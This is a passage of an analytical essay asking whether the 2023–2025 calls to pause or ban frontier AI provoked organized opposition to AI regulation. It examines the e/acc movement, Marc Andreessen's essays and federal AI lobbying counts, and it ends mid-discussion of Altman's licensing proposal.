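# Did calls to pause frontier AI provoke a backlash against AI regulation?

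## The calls to pause AI and the claim that they backfired

Since March 2023, researchers, campaigners and, more recently, the heads of some AI companies have publicly asked developers and governments to pause, slow, shut down or prohibit work on the most advanced AI systems. These pause calls concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and would not affect most other AI. Over the same period, technologists, companies and politicians organized against AI regulation, and in 2025 policy shifted in their favor. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January, the Paris AI summit in February shifted its focus towards investment, and the federal government then tried to override state AI laws.

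Some people who fear advanced AI think the calls helped cause the reversals by making opposition to AI regulation stronger than it would otherwise have been. This is hard to settle because nobody can rerun 2023 without the calls. Backlash here means organized opposition to AI regulation or to AI safety advocates, the people who work to prevent catastrophic harm from AI. It does not include public hostility to AI itself, which if anything helps the case for regulation.

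### What the campaigners asked for

The best-known call came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, with a government moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The labs would spend the time writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The letter excluded "a pause on AI development in general". It also asked, with no six-month limit, for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing, and liability for harm that AI causes. The letter therefore requested regulation as well as a pause, which complicates any attempt to blame a backlash on the pause alone.

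The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, and the letter eventually had more than 31,000 signatures. The early list of signatories was unreliable because the text leaked before its launch and someone maliciously added people who had not signed. Critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and the institute suggested a threshold based on the computation used in a training run.

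No pause followed. Musk said in June 2023 that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree" to one (Mollman, 2023), and Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies either. Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* credited it with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI. The article also noted that, since the letter, voters had become worried, companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and regulators in Europe and China had hurried to finish their rules. The order of events is little evidence that the letter caused these developments. European lawmakers, for example, were already negotiating their AI rules when the letter became news (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

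Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent some twenty years warning that superhuman AI could kill everyone, thought the letter far too weak. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME on 29 March 2023, he explained that he had not signed because the letter's backers were "asking for too little" to solve the problem (Yudkowsky, 2023). He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big clusters of specialized chips, track every such chip sold, and set a ceiling on computing power and lower it over the years. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

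No government adopted the plan, but it got attention. One commenter on the forum pointed out that it had come up at a White House press briefing. Another expected it to "just alienate people" and to cost safety researchers credibility. A third had sent the article to four friends outside the field and reported that one now favoured drastically slowing AI down, while another wanted safeguards but found the piece overwrought. These are anecdotes, but they show that people worried about the calls backfiring from the start, before there was much of a backlash.

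The third document is easy to confuse with a pause call, but it proposed neither a pause nor any other policy. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signers. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, though Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Altman had earlier complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023), but he signed this statement, which did not ask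 for one. The statement gave political cover to people worried about extinction, because anyone who called that worry fringe now had to explain why people building the technology had signed.

The Future of Life Institute launched a more ambitious appeal on 22 October 2025, more than two years after it asked for a six-month pause (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The institute's announcement, since reposted as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative media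 figures Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. By August 2026 the institute counted about 134,000 signatures.

The institute also released a poll, which found that 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 percent supported robust regulation, and 5 percent backed the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark concluded from the last figure that 95 percent do not want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, because the 95 percent includes anyone who would accept the race under modest rules.

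Signatories disagreed about what the statement asked for. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that the statement gave no detail on how a moratorium would work, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the detail. No government has enacted the prohibition. In September 2026 Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, was still asking governments to halt the most dangerous lines of development, though by then the UN secretary-general was also calling for "responsible pacing" (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*).

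### Opponents, and people who only declined to sign

People opposed these demands for quite different reasons. Accelerationists want developers to build AI as fast as possible, so they reject the purpose of a pause, not just its terms. Their online movement, effective accelerationism (e/acc), began in 2022, the year before the letter.

Commercial opponents are companies and investors who expect regulation to raise their costs or help their competitors, though they seldom say so. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, told the Financial Times in June 2023 that the pause was "not plausibly implementable" and that debating extinction was an absurd use of the public's attention. Both points might be sincere, but they also suit an AI company, so observers usually have to infer a commercial motive from a person's position.

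Opponents who cite national competition argue that if the United States slows down, China will not. The Future of Life Institute replied in 2023 that six months is too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody wins by launching a system that may be uncontrollable. The first point holds only for a short pause. The objection is much stronger against an indefinite ban, and Yudkowsky's proposal to enforce such a ban worldwide was in effect a reply to it.

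The China argument also appealed to people who were deeply worried about AI. Hinton, who had just left Google to speak about the dangers, told NPR that "the research will happen in China if it doesn't happen here". In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" but also said that the threat was existential and close. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, described a collective action problem, in which any company that stops alone puts itself at a disadvantage.

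Hassabis is perhaps the clearest example of a critic of the pause who was not an accelerationist. He did not sign the 2023 letter, but he signed the extinction statement two months later. He has since explained that a pause binding only the signers would be useless, and that a long moratorium could make matters worse because chips would keep improving and many more people would be able to build dangerous systems when it ended. At Davos in January 2026 he said that a slightly slower pace might be good, as Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reported. When an interviewer there asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, he answered "I think so" (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). In July he proposed a US-led watchdog that would test frontier models and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, according to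 Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Counting every refusal to sign as backlash would include Hassabis, Hinton and Yudkowsky, and would badly overstate how much backlash there was.

### Three explanations of the backlash

The first explanation, the provocation claim, is that the calls frightened or angered people who would otherwise have stayed quiet, or discredited moderates who wanted milder rules. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, made an early version of this claim in 2023, when he told Axios that the letter's backers had lost credibility with AI developers. "It hurts the cause," he said. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the case more fully in a June 2024 essay excerpted in *GPT2 five years on*. He warned safety advocates that they did not see the "costs of counterreaction" and might be strengthening their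 own opposition. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* argued in 2025 that a popular movement makes mistakes in public and that opponents blame every safety organization for them, a link that shared funders make easy to draw. Whether advocates should therefore moderate their demands is a separate dispute.

Sociologists call what Clark describes a countermovement, meaning a movement that organizes in response to another movement and opposes its aims. The simplest form of the provocation claim has a timing problem, because a movement founded in 2022 did not arise in response to a letter of 2023. The movement may still have grown because of the letter, or have arisen in response to earlier warnings about AI. A countermovement also does not prove that the first movement made a mistake, since people rarely organize against a cause that is making no progress.

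The second explanation is that the backlash would have come anyway. AI companies had large sums at stake, the parties in Washington were dividing over technology as over much else, and rivalry with China made any restraint look like a concession. *The current AI strategic landscape*, by a veteran campaigner, compares the situation with the long fight over climate change, where companies and governments stood against experts and much of the public. A small piece of evidence for this view is that the British government published its approach to AI on the day the pause letter made the news, promising to avoid "heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation". Officials cannot have written it in reply to the letter, but it was a statement of policy and not organized opposition, so it shows only that a preference for light rules existed before the letter.

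The third explanation is that other policies provoked the backlash. These may have included President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and state bills that would have imposed duties on the same companies. A firm that ignores an open letter may well hire lobbyists to fight a binding rule. People cite Clark's essay against pause campaigners, but it fits this explanation almost as well, because it lists a worldwide shutdown alongside licences for AI developers, restrictions on open-source models and new compliance agencies.

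The first and third explanations can be combined. If a pause call helped produce a rule, and the rule then provoked the opposition, the call contributed indirectly. Showing this requires evidence for both steps, and the evidence for the first is often weaker because officials had their own reasons to regulate.

### How to tell the explanations apart

No single piece of evidence separates the three, but four tests help in any particular episode:

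1. Did the opposition start, or clearly grow, after a pause call?
2. Did the opponents themselves name pause calls as their reason for acting?
3. Is there another cause that would have been sufficient by itself?
4. Did things turn out differently where pause calls were weak or absent?

Timing can rule out provocation more easily than it can establish it. Opposition that existed before a call to pause cannot have been caused by that call. Opposition that grew after the 2023 letter may have had other causes, because in the same year ChatGPT became famous, money poured into AI and governments began to write rules.

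The second test needs some care because the language opponents use does not show why they acted. They call people who warn of extinction "doomers", and they accuse companies that support safety rules of regulatory capture, meaning that the rules would end up serving the established firms they are supposed to restrain. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* reported. An investor protecting a portfolio, an official worried about China and a committed accelerationist could all use the word "doomer". Better evidence would be a statement by a donor, lobbyist or official, or a document from the time, saying that a particular call brought them into the fight. Rhetoric may still matter by persuading others. If a remark about airstrikes helped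 a lobbyist to win over an undecided legislator, it strengthened the opposition without having motivated the lobbyist, which is a smaller effect than the one Clark feared.

Even if companies had enough other reasons to fight a bill, the calls to pause might have made them fight it harder. But someone who blames the calls then has to point to that extra effort.

The last test is the most informative and the hardest to apply, because press coverage of the 2023 letter reached nearly everywhere. The remaining options are to compare bills unrelated to a pause, or countries and years in which campaigners were quieter. The October 2025 statement offers a different, rough comparison. It demanded much more than the letter did, yet Bannon and Beck signed it while a Republican administration was working to loosen AI rules. Their signatures would be hard to explain if stronger demands reliably drove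 conservatives into opposition, although a few media figures are a poor guide to how donors and officials behave.

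## The accelerationist reply to the 2023 letter

If the pause calls provoked anyone, accelerationists seem the most likely. They treated AI safety advocates as enemies, they became much better known in the months after the Future of Life Institute's letter, and their most famous supporter, the investor Marc Andreessen, publicly attacked people who wanted to ban AI. But the movement was already ten months old when the letter came out, and its founders were already complaining about AI safety.

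### What the movement believed before the letter

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), grew out of late-night audio chats on Twitter during the pandemic. The regulars used pseudonyms, and many were engineers at big tech companies who found their employers timid. In May 2022 four of them published a newsletter. One of them, "Beff Jezos", announced the movement in a tweet that he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost", according to *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic essay by Nadia Asparouhova in The New Atlantis. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist. The investor Joe Lonsdale writes in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* that Verdon led work on quantum deep learning at Google X, the company's lab for speculative projects, and then founded a computing startup called Extropic.

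The main early statement of the movement's ideas was Beff Jezos and bayeslord's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (July 2022). They began with the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter exposed to a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture and use up more of that energy. They took life to be one such form, and evolution, intelligence and companies to be later ones. They saw capitalism as itself a kind of intelligence, because it moves resources towards whatever is useful to civilization. They concluded that people should speed the process up and follow what they called the "will of the universe".

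They argued against regulation using a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their summary, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. If a market behaves like a population, rules that make companies more alike reduce the variance and slow improvement. They added that an economy is too complex for any regulator to predict well enough to steer it.

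The physics does not support the politics very well. England's theory is contested, and even if it is right, it describes what matter tends to do, not what people should want. A reader commenting on the newsletter made this point by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe would rather recycle her nutrients. Fisher's theorem has a similar gap, since fitness means reproductive success, and a company can multiply while doing harm. Critics were more disturbed by Verdon's comfort with the idea that machines might one day replace biological humans. Many supporters ignored all this. The investor Nick Davidov told Io Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, that for him e/acc meant using progress to fix the problems that progress causes.

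*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* contrasts its view with that of the "anti-AGI factions of EA". AGI is AI that can match humans at any task, and EA is effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that funds much AI safety work. The name e/acc is itself a pun on effective altruism. This matters for the provocation claim because it shows that the e/acc movement already opposed these factions by the summer of 2022, before anyone had published a pause letter.

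In a Twitter discussion in early 2023, a few weeks before the letter, the founders of e/acc explained why they had started it. According to an informal transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Verdon recalled that "EA was a popular movement, and we decided to troll them a bit." His co-founder bayeslord gave more serious reasons. A 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom had unsettled him, because he took it to recommend worldwide surveillance and a world government as protection against dangerous inventions. He had also watched Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who financed effective altruism, gain political influence. On this evidence, people associated with AI safety helped provoke e/acc before the pause calls, through philosophy papers and political money.

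Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley, took part in the same conversation. He was not sure that he counted as "a full effective accelerationist", but he compared AI safety writers to Lenin, an obscure pamphleteer until a foreign government backed him. He thought European officials were open to such ideas because they already regulated on the precautionary principle. When someone asked how to stop this, he suggested warning people, building before the rules arrived, or settling in for "a long war". The group also talked about limits on AI chips and licenses for training models. Before Yudkowsky wrote about airstrikes in TIME, Andreessen was already asking what might make the dispute violent. He reasoned that someone who truly expected the end of the world would do anything.

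### How it grew in 2023

The movement's size is hard to judge because it had no membership rolls, and one would-be ally who looked for conferences, meetings or foundations found none. According to bayeslord, the audio chats at first drew five or ten people, perhaps twenty. By early March 2023 he was saying that the label had gone viral, to the founders' surprise. It had already attracted Andreessen's attention. But Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit and asked many of the questions that day, still thought e/acc was "kind of a nerdy thing".

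The e/acc movement became much more visible after March. By the end of the year Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" to their social media profiles. Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer who later organized a gathering of about 65 people, including well-known founders and investors, first came across the movement in May or June. In November hundreds of people danced under a banner reading "ACCELERATE OR DIE" at an e/acc club night that Verdon's company co-sponsored. In late December Verdon defended billionaires on Lex Fridman's popular podcast, and Fortune (2023) covered his remarks.

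This passes the weaker form of the timing test, since the opposition clearly grew after a call for a pause. But 2023 was also the first full year of ChatGPT, when anything about AI found a larger audience, and effective altruism had lost much of its standing because Bankman-Fried's business had collapsed the previous November. We cannot tell from the signs of growth how much each of these influences mattered, and none of the supporters mentioned above said that the letter had brought them in.

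The clearest jump in attention came from the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, not from a call for a pause. Altman was back in charge within days. Molly White's *Effective obfuscation*, in Citation Needed, dated the term's entry into the mainstream to this episode. Some of the board members had ties to effective altruism, and e/acc supporters took the firing as an attempt to stop AI. One young entrepreneur called it "the doomer terrorist opening salvo". A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part in the decision, and that the board mainly feared Altman was escaping its supervision. Perhaps the pause calls earlier that year had primed people to see a management dispute as a plot to shut down AI. That would be a real but indirect effect, though people who had been mocking effective altruists since 2022 needed little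 priming.

In The New Atlantis, Asparouhova described e/acc as a reaction to technologists who had begun to worry about their own work, and gave the letter and the extinction statement of May 2023 as examples of that worry. But she thought the quarrel over AI safety could not explain why e/acc appealed to so many people who did not work on AI. She attributed that appeal to the public anger at tech companies after the 2016 election, which had left many in the industry ashamed. Verdon similarly said he wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a less flattering explanation. He said e/acc comforted highly paid researchers who resented the moral judgments of effective altruists.

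In March 2023 the musician Grimes, who moved in the same circles as e/acc's founders, accused them of provoking the other side. She told them that they were "freaking people out" and causing nonprofits to agitate for government regulation. She may have been right about some nonprofits. If so, each side was helping the other gain supporters, and picking one statement as the start of the quarrel is somewhat arbitrary.

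The calls to pause did not create e/acc or provide its first enemy. They may have expanded its audience, but ChatGPT and the OpenAI crisis probably expanded it more.

### Andreessen's essay of June 2023

The case for provocation is stronger for Andreessen than for the movement he supported. In June 2023, about a week after the extinction statement, he published "Why AI Will Save the World" on the website of his firm, a16z. He rejected four fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful content, take all the jobs, and cause crippling inequality. He accepted a fifth, that it will help bad people do bad things, but thought existing laws and defensive uses of AI could deal with it. He thought the greatest risk was that China would win.

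Andreessen based his theory of who wanted AI regulation on the history of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed alcohol was ruinous, and bootleggers supported it because they made money selling illegal liquor. In the AI version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear the technology, and the bootleggers are company bosses who would profit from rules that kept out startups and free, open-source models. Andreessen thought the bootleggers usually win. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers promoted as a cure for banks that were "too big to fail". The same banks grew much larger after it passed.

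This is a reasonable warning about regulatory capture, but it fits the pause letter badly. The letter would have stopped work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, and OpenAI, which had built GPT-4, had a lot to lose. A bootlegger would have preferred the regulation Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for in May 2023, which his company would help the government design. Andreessen also admitted that exposing people's motives does not refute their arguments, and he then argued with the Baptists directly.

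Here Andreessen attacked the radical calls, writing that believers in killer AI wanted "bizarre and extreme restrictions", from a ban on AI development up to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war". He did not name Yudkowsky, but the airstrikes match Yudkowsky's TIME article. Later, in a passage comparing AI safety to an apocalyptic cult, he added "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI". Yudkowsky had accepted some risk of nuclear war but had not proposed nuclear strikes. Andreessen was not aiming here at the six-month pause, whose backers had explicitly said that they did not want to stop AI development in general, so if a call provoked him, it was the more extreme one in TIME.

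Andreessen said that Yudkowsky's TIME article did provoke him. Because these people were already calling for physical violence, he said, he would question their motives, which he would not normally do. He then accused them of wanting credit for the importance of their work, of being paid to be "doomers", and of having joined a cult. Few opponents of AI regulation have attributed their own behavior so directly to a particular demand. But his explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because he was questioning their motives before the article appeared. In the discussion that spring, he had already described AI safety thinkers as a "priestly class" with a communist impulse to run the world. The article gave him a far better example to use, and probably made more readers willing to believe the accusation.

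Andreessen also had a serious objection to a ban. He argued that AI is "math and code", unlike plutonium, which is hard to obtain, so enforcing a ban would take a world government that monitored every computer. But Yudkowsky's plan was to track specialized chips, which are much closer to plutonium than code is. Andreessen partly conceded this a few weeks later in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. He agreed that governments can try to control advanced chips because making them takes such specialized machinery, but he doubted that this would hold China back for long.

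In discussing the second of his five fears, he turned to a separate group of opponents, the people who wanted to stop AI systems from producing hate speech and misinformation. He urged readers not to "let the thought police suppress AI", drawing on the fights over moderating social media, which he had seen up close. Once a company agrees to remove the very worst material, he wrote, officials and activists will demand that it remove more and more. He expected the fight over what AI may produce to matter even more than the one over social media.

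These opponents were often different people from those behind the pause letter, and some of them disliked it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) recount in *Views on AI aren't binary* how researchers who work on the present harms of AI criticized the letter for dwelling on speculative risks. Andreessen remarked that people worried about extinction were frustrated by the newer concerns, but he attacked both groups. He would have made much the same arguments against the "thought police" and against rules that favor large firms if nobody had asked for a pause.

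### Why he said he wrote it

Andreessen discussed his reasons later that month with Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. He first said that the tech industry has a duty to explain itself, then described a "specific frustration" with an anti-AI movement he found unscientific and hysterical. He said people could hold whatever opinions they liked, but the "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington, and it's arrived in Brussels". Demands for laws, he said, had reached a point where "I felt like I couldn't just let that continue."

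This is about the best evidence of motive in the 2023 debate. A prominent opponent said, within weeks, that other people's alarm had brought him into the fight. But he was moved by that alarm reaching government, which fits the third explanation, that regulation provoked the backlash, better than the first. Much of the pressure in the two capitals also came from sources other than the letter. European lawmakers were working on their AI rules before it appeared. Shin (2023) pointed out in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that Altman, who had criticized the letter, was among those urging Congress to regulate.

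Andreessen gave Thompson another reason for becoming more vocal. Some of the "doomers" were important inventors of the technology, and he thought the public would wrongly trust them to predict its effects on society. He compared them to the nuclear physicists who had campaigned against nuclear power. Several such inventors had signed the extinction statement shortly before his essay came out, so that statement may have bothered him as much as the texts that called for a pause, even though it did not call for one.

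Andreessen would probably have published an essay against AI regulation in 2023 whatever Yudkowsky wrote, though it might have said less about cults. He had made a similar complaint in "It's Time to Build" in April 2020, after New York ran short of protective equipment for hospital workers. He also said that his firm was "a hundred percent on the side of innovation" and backed startups in many fields, including cryptocurrency, where Thompson thought the firm's reputation had suffered, so his opposition to restrictions extended to technologies that no pause campaign had touched. Thompson noted that investors tend to talk up their own investments, and suggested that the essay's passage on China might be there because it would go down well in Washington. Andreessen joked about the first point and answered the second by discussing Chinese espionage.

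### The manifesto and its enemies

Andreessen returned to the subject on 16 October 2023 with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which is closer to e/acc than his June essay. He said he believed in accelerationism, praised the "techno-capital machine", a favorite phrase of Verdon's, and listed Verdon's pseudonym among the manifesto's patron saints. He also wrote that when people die because someone prevented a life-saving AI from existing, that is "a form of murder". Anyone who holds this view has to reject a pause of any length.

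Yet AI safety was only one of many things Andreessen opposed. In a passage that 404 Media quoted in full, he described a "mass demoralization campaign" that had gone on for sixty years under a dozen names. He listed "existential risk" first, followed by sustainability, social responsibility, trust and safety, tech ethics, risk management and the limits of growth, among others. Elsewhere he added the "ivory tower" and its credentialed experts. A second Fortune article (2023) described the manifesto as a defense of libertarian capitalism, which seems right. His firm's later summary of a podcast, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), likewise described the target as pessimism about technology in general. The economics writer Noah Smith welcomed the manifesto as a cure for the gloom of the 2010s in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*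 (Noahpinion).

"Existential risk" heads Andreessen's list of things to fight, and few people outside a small field used the phrase before 2023, which gives the provocation claim some support. The public warnings of that year probably moved AI safety up his list. But most of the list was older than the warnings, and he would have had enough material for a manifesto without them.

### Political influence before 2024

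Any effect the calls had on e/acc could have changed policy only if the movement's supporters had influence over policy, and in 2023 they had little. Asparouhova found that the movement had no agenda and that its supporters split about evenly between left and right in an informal Twitter poll. The well-known people she listed as attracted to it were mostly investors and founders, along with one former government official, Jim O'Neill. Tan's political work was in San Francisco, on recall campaigns and public safety. Some founders, including Masad, were traveling to Washington to make a positive case for AI, but this was ordinary lobbying that did not depend on the e/acc label. The government's best-known comment on the movement came in December 2023, when Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, warned against it by name and said that with AI "you can't break things".

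Andreessen had far more money and better access than the anonymous accounts, and he used them later, when he endorsed Trump in 2024 and his firm became a large spender on elections. By June 2025, Metcalf's *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism* (2025) described accelerationism as what binds the American far right to the owners of the tech industry. Metcalf is a critic, and he uses the word broadly enough to include writers who want to replace democracy with a monarch, so his account is little evidence of how much Verdon's followers contributed. To explain the reversals of 2025, it would be more useful to know what wealthy investors and companies were telling officials in private while the accelerationists were arguing online.

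## Lobbying on AI in Washington, 2023 to 2024

Companies rarely publish what they tell officials in private. But the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires an organization that pays people to discuss particular laws or rules with Congress or federal agencies to report the topics and its total lobbying spending every quarter. If the pause calls mobilized industry, these reports should show it.

### The counts

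Two nonprofits have counted AI lobbying, and their numbers differ mainly because they searched for different words. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, counts every organization that wrote "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in a lobbying report. Its total rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023 (Henshall 2024, *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy*). Later versions put the 2023 total at 458 or 460, perhaps because late reports kept arriving.

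Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, also searched for related subjects such as driverless vehicles and facial recognition. Cheng and Tanglis (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, counted 272 clients in 2022 and 566 in 2023. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, added data centers to the search, which raised the group's totals for both years.

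Organizations that reported lobbying the federal government on AI:

| Year | OpenSecrets | Public Citizen, 2024 search | Public Citizen, 2026 search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 158 | 272 | 304 |
| 2023 | about 460 | 566 | 594 |
| 2024 | 648 | no figure | 821 |
| 2025 | no figure | no figure | 1,024 |

Both counts of organizations lobbying on AI rose by about 300 in 2023. The first nearly tripled, while Public Citizen's doubled because its wider search started from a higher base. Growth after 2023 was slower than some headlines suggested. *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) put the rise from 458 to 648 at 141 percent, but it is 41 percent.

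Tanglis and O'Grady found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI at least once in 2025. They made up 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. The number of individuals who lobbied on AI in 2023 was 2,136. Cheng and Tanglis had reported 3,410 lobbyists for that year, but their figure counts a person once for every client, so it isn't comparable with the 2025 figure.

### When the rise began

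The pause letter made the news on 29 March 2023, two days before the first quarter ended, so nearly all the lobbying in that quarter's reports came before it. OpenSecrets' *Federal lobbying on artificial intelligence grows as legislative efforts stall* counts 129 organizations lobbying on AI that quarter, four fifths of the total for all of 2022. That may not be much of a rise, since many organizations report every quarter. Izaguirre (2023), in *Companies leaping into AI lobbying fray*, found more than 30 groups that had mentioned AI for the first time in that quarter or the one before. They included Spotify, the health insurers' trade association and Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder would soon attack the "doomers" in print.

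The number of organizations lobbying on AI rose most steeply after the letter, to 235 in the second quarter and 323 in the third. If ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had drawn the lobbyists by itself, the jump would probably have come a quarter sooner. Something that happened in the spring therefore probably mattered, and the letter is one candidate. But OpenAI also released GPT-4 in March, and Congress held hearings on AI in May. Izaguirre mentioned both the hearings and the technology in explaining the rush. Members of Congress introduced at least 48 AI bills during the year. Divyansh Kaushik, a Washington consultant, told Henshall that Congress had been writing AI bills for a long time, and that the new scale of it was "driving a lot of this engagement."

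Cheng and Tanglis attribute the growth to the technology and to President Biden's executive order. The order cannot explain most of it, because the number of organizations had already more than doubled by the time Biden signed it on 30 October. But it could help explain the increase in lobbying of the White House, where the number of lobbyists working on AI rose from 323 in the first quarter to 931 in the fourth.

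The bills these companies lobbied on also suggest that they were not mainly responding to calls for a pause. Microsoft reported work on at least 12 AI bills, Google on four, and Meta and Amazon on three each. The bills OpenSecrets describes would have required labels on AI-generated media, set up a commission to advise the government, or made companies assess the effects of algorithms used in housing and lending, and none would have stopped a training run. Most of the lobbyists' clients also did not build frontier models. Technology firms hired only about a fifth of the AI lobbyists in 2023, and the rest worked for banks, universities, drug companies, carmakers and others that had little to fear from a pause on frontier models.

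The letter may still have had an indirect effect, by making Congress more interested in AI and therefore more worth lobbying. Lobbying on AI would surely have grown in 2023 without the letter, and the reports cannot show whether the letter made it grow faster.

### Who was lobbying against what

Lobbying reports list the issues an organization lobbied on but not which side it took. Three quarters of the organizations in OpenSecrets' 2023 total were new to lobbying on AI. Henshall's list of these newcomers includes Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, but also the AFL-CIO union federation, the NAACP and two groups founded out of concern about dangerous AI. One of those two groups, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, is therefore counted in a total that people cite as a measure of the backlash. Anthropic's lobbying is also hard to count as backlash. It spent $210,000 in the first nine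 months of 2023 lobbying for more money for the government's standards institute and for a bill to give researchers computing power.

Still, corporations and their trade groups hired 85 percent of the lobbyists that year, and their budgets were far larger. Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent over $10 million on lobbying of all kinds, while the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent $80,000. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their spending went to AI, because the law requires them to report only a total. The $94 million that The Internet Patrol and others gave for AI lobbying in the first quarter of 2023 also appears to be the organizations' total spending on lobbying of all kinds.

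Lobbying reports also group topics together. cainhillier's *Feeling the Elephant* describes a report from late 2024 on $60,000 that Microsoft had paid an outside firm. The lobbyists listed AI in one entry with cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance and the law on websites' liability for what users post. The entry doesn't show how much of the quarter they spent on AI. Some of the growth in reported AI lobbying may also be relabeling. Two congressional staffers told Henshall that they were meeting about as many lobbyists as before, but that more of them wanted to talk about AI.

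Interviews are better evidence of motive. Companies that publicly supported regulation tended to ask privately for voluntary or very permissive rules, according to Henshall's sources in and around Congress. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported that by September 2024 most AI lobbyists' main aim was to persuade Washington that fears about AI were overblown and that it need not copy the European Union's new AI law. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who works on AI, summed up their message as "don't do what the EU has done." Lobbyists were therefore arguing against the alarm that pause campaigners had helped spread, but the example they gave lawmakers was the EU law, which European politicians had begun negotiating before the letter.

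### Altman's licenses and the philanthropists' fellows

The first big fight in Washington was over licensing, and Sam Altman, a critic of the pause letter, started much of it. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license companies to build the most powerful models and be able to revoke the licenses. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted something similar. Anthropic's Jack Clark disagreed, and tweeted in June that licensing "looks like picking winners". In September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, included licensing in their plan for an AI law.

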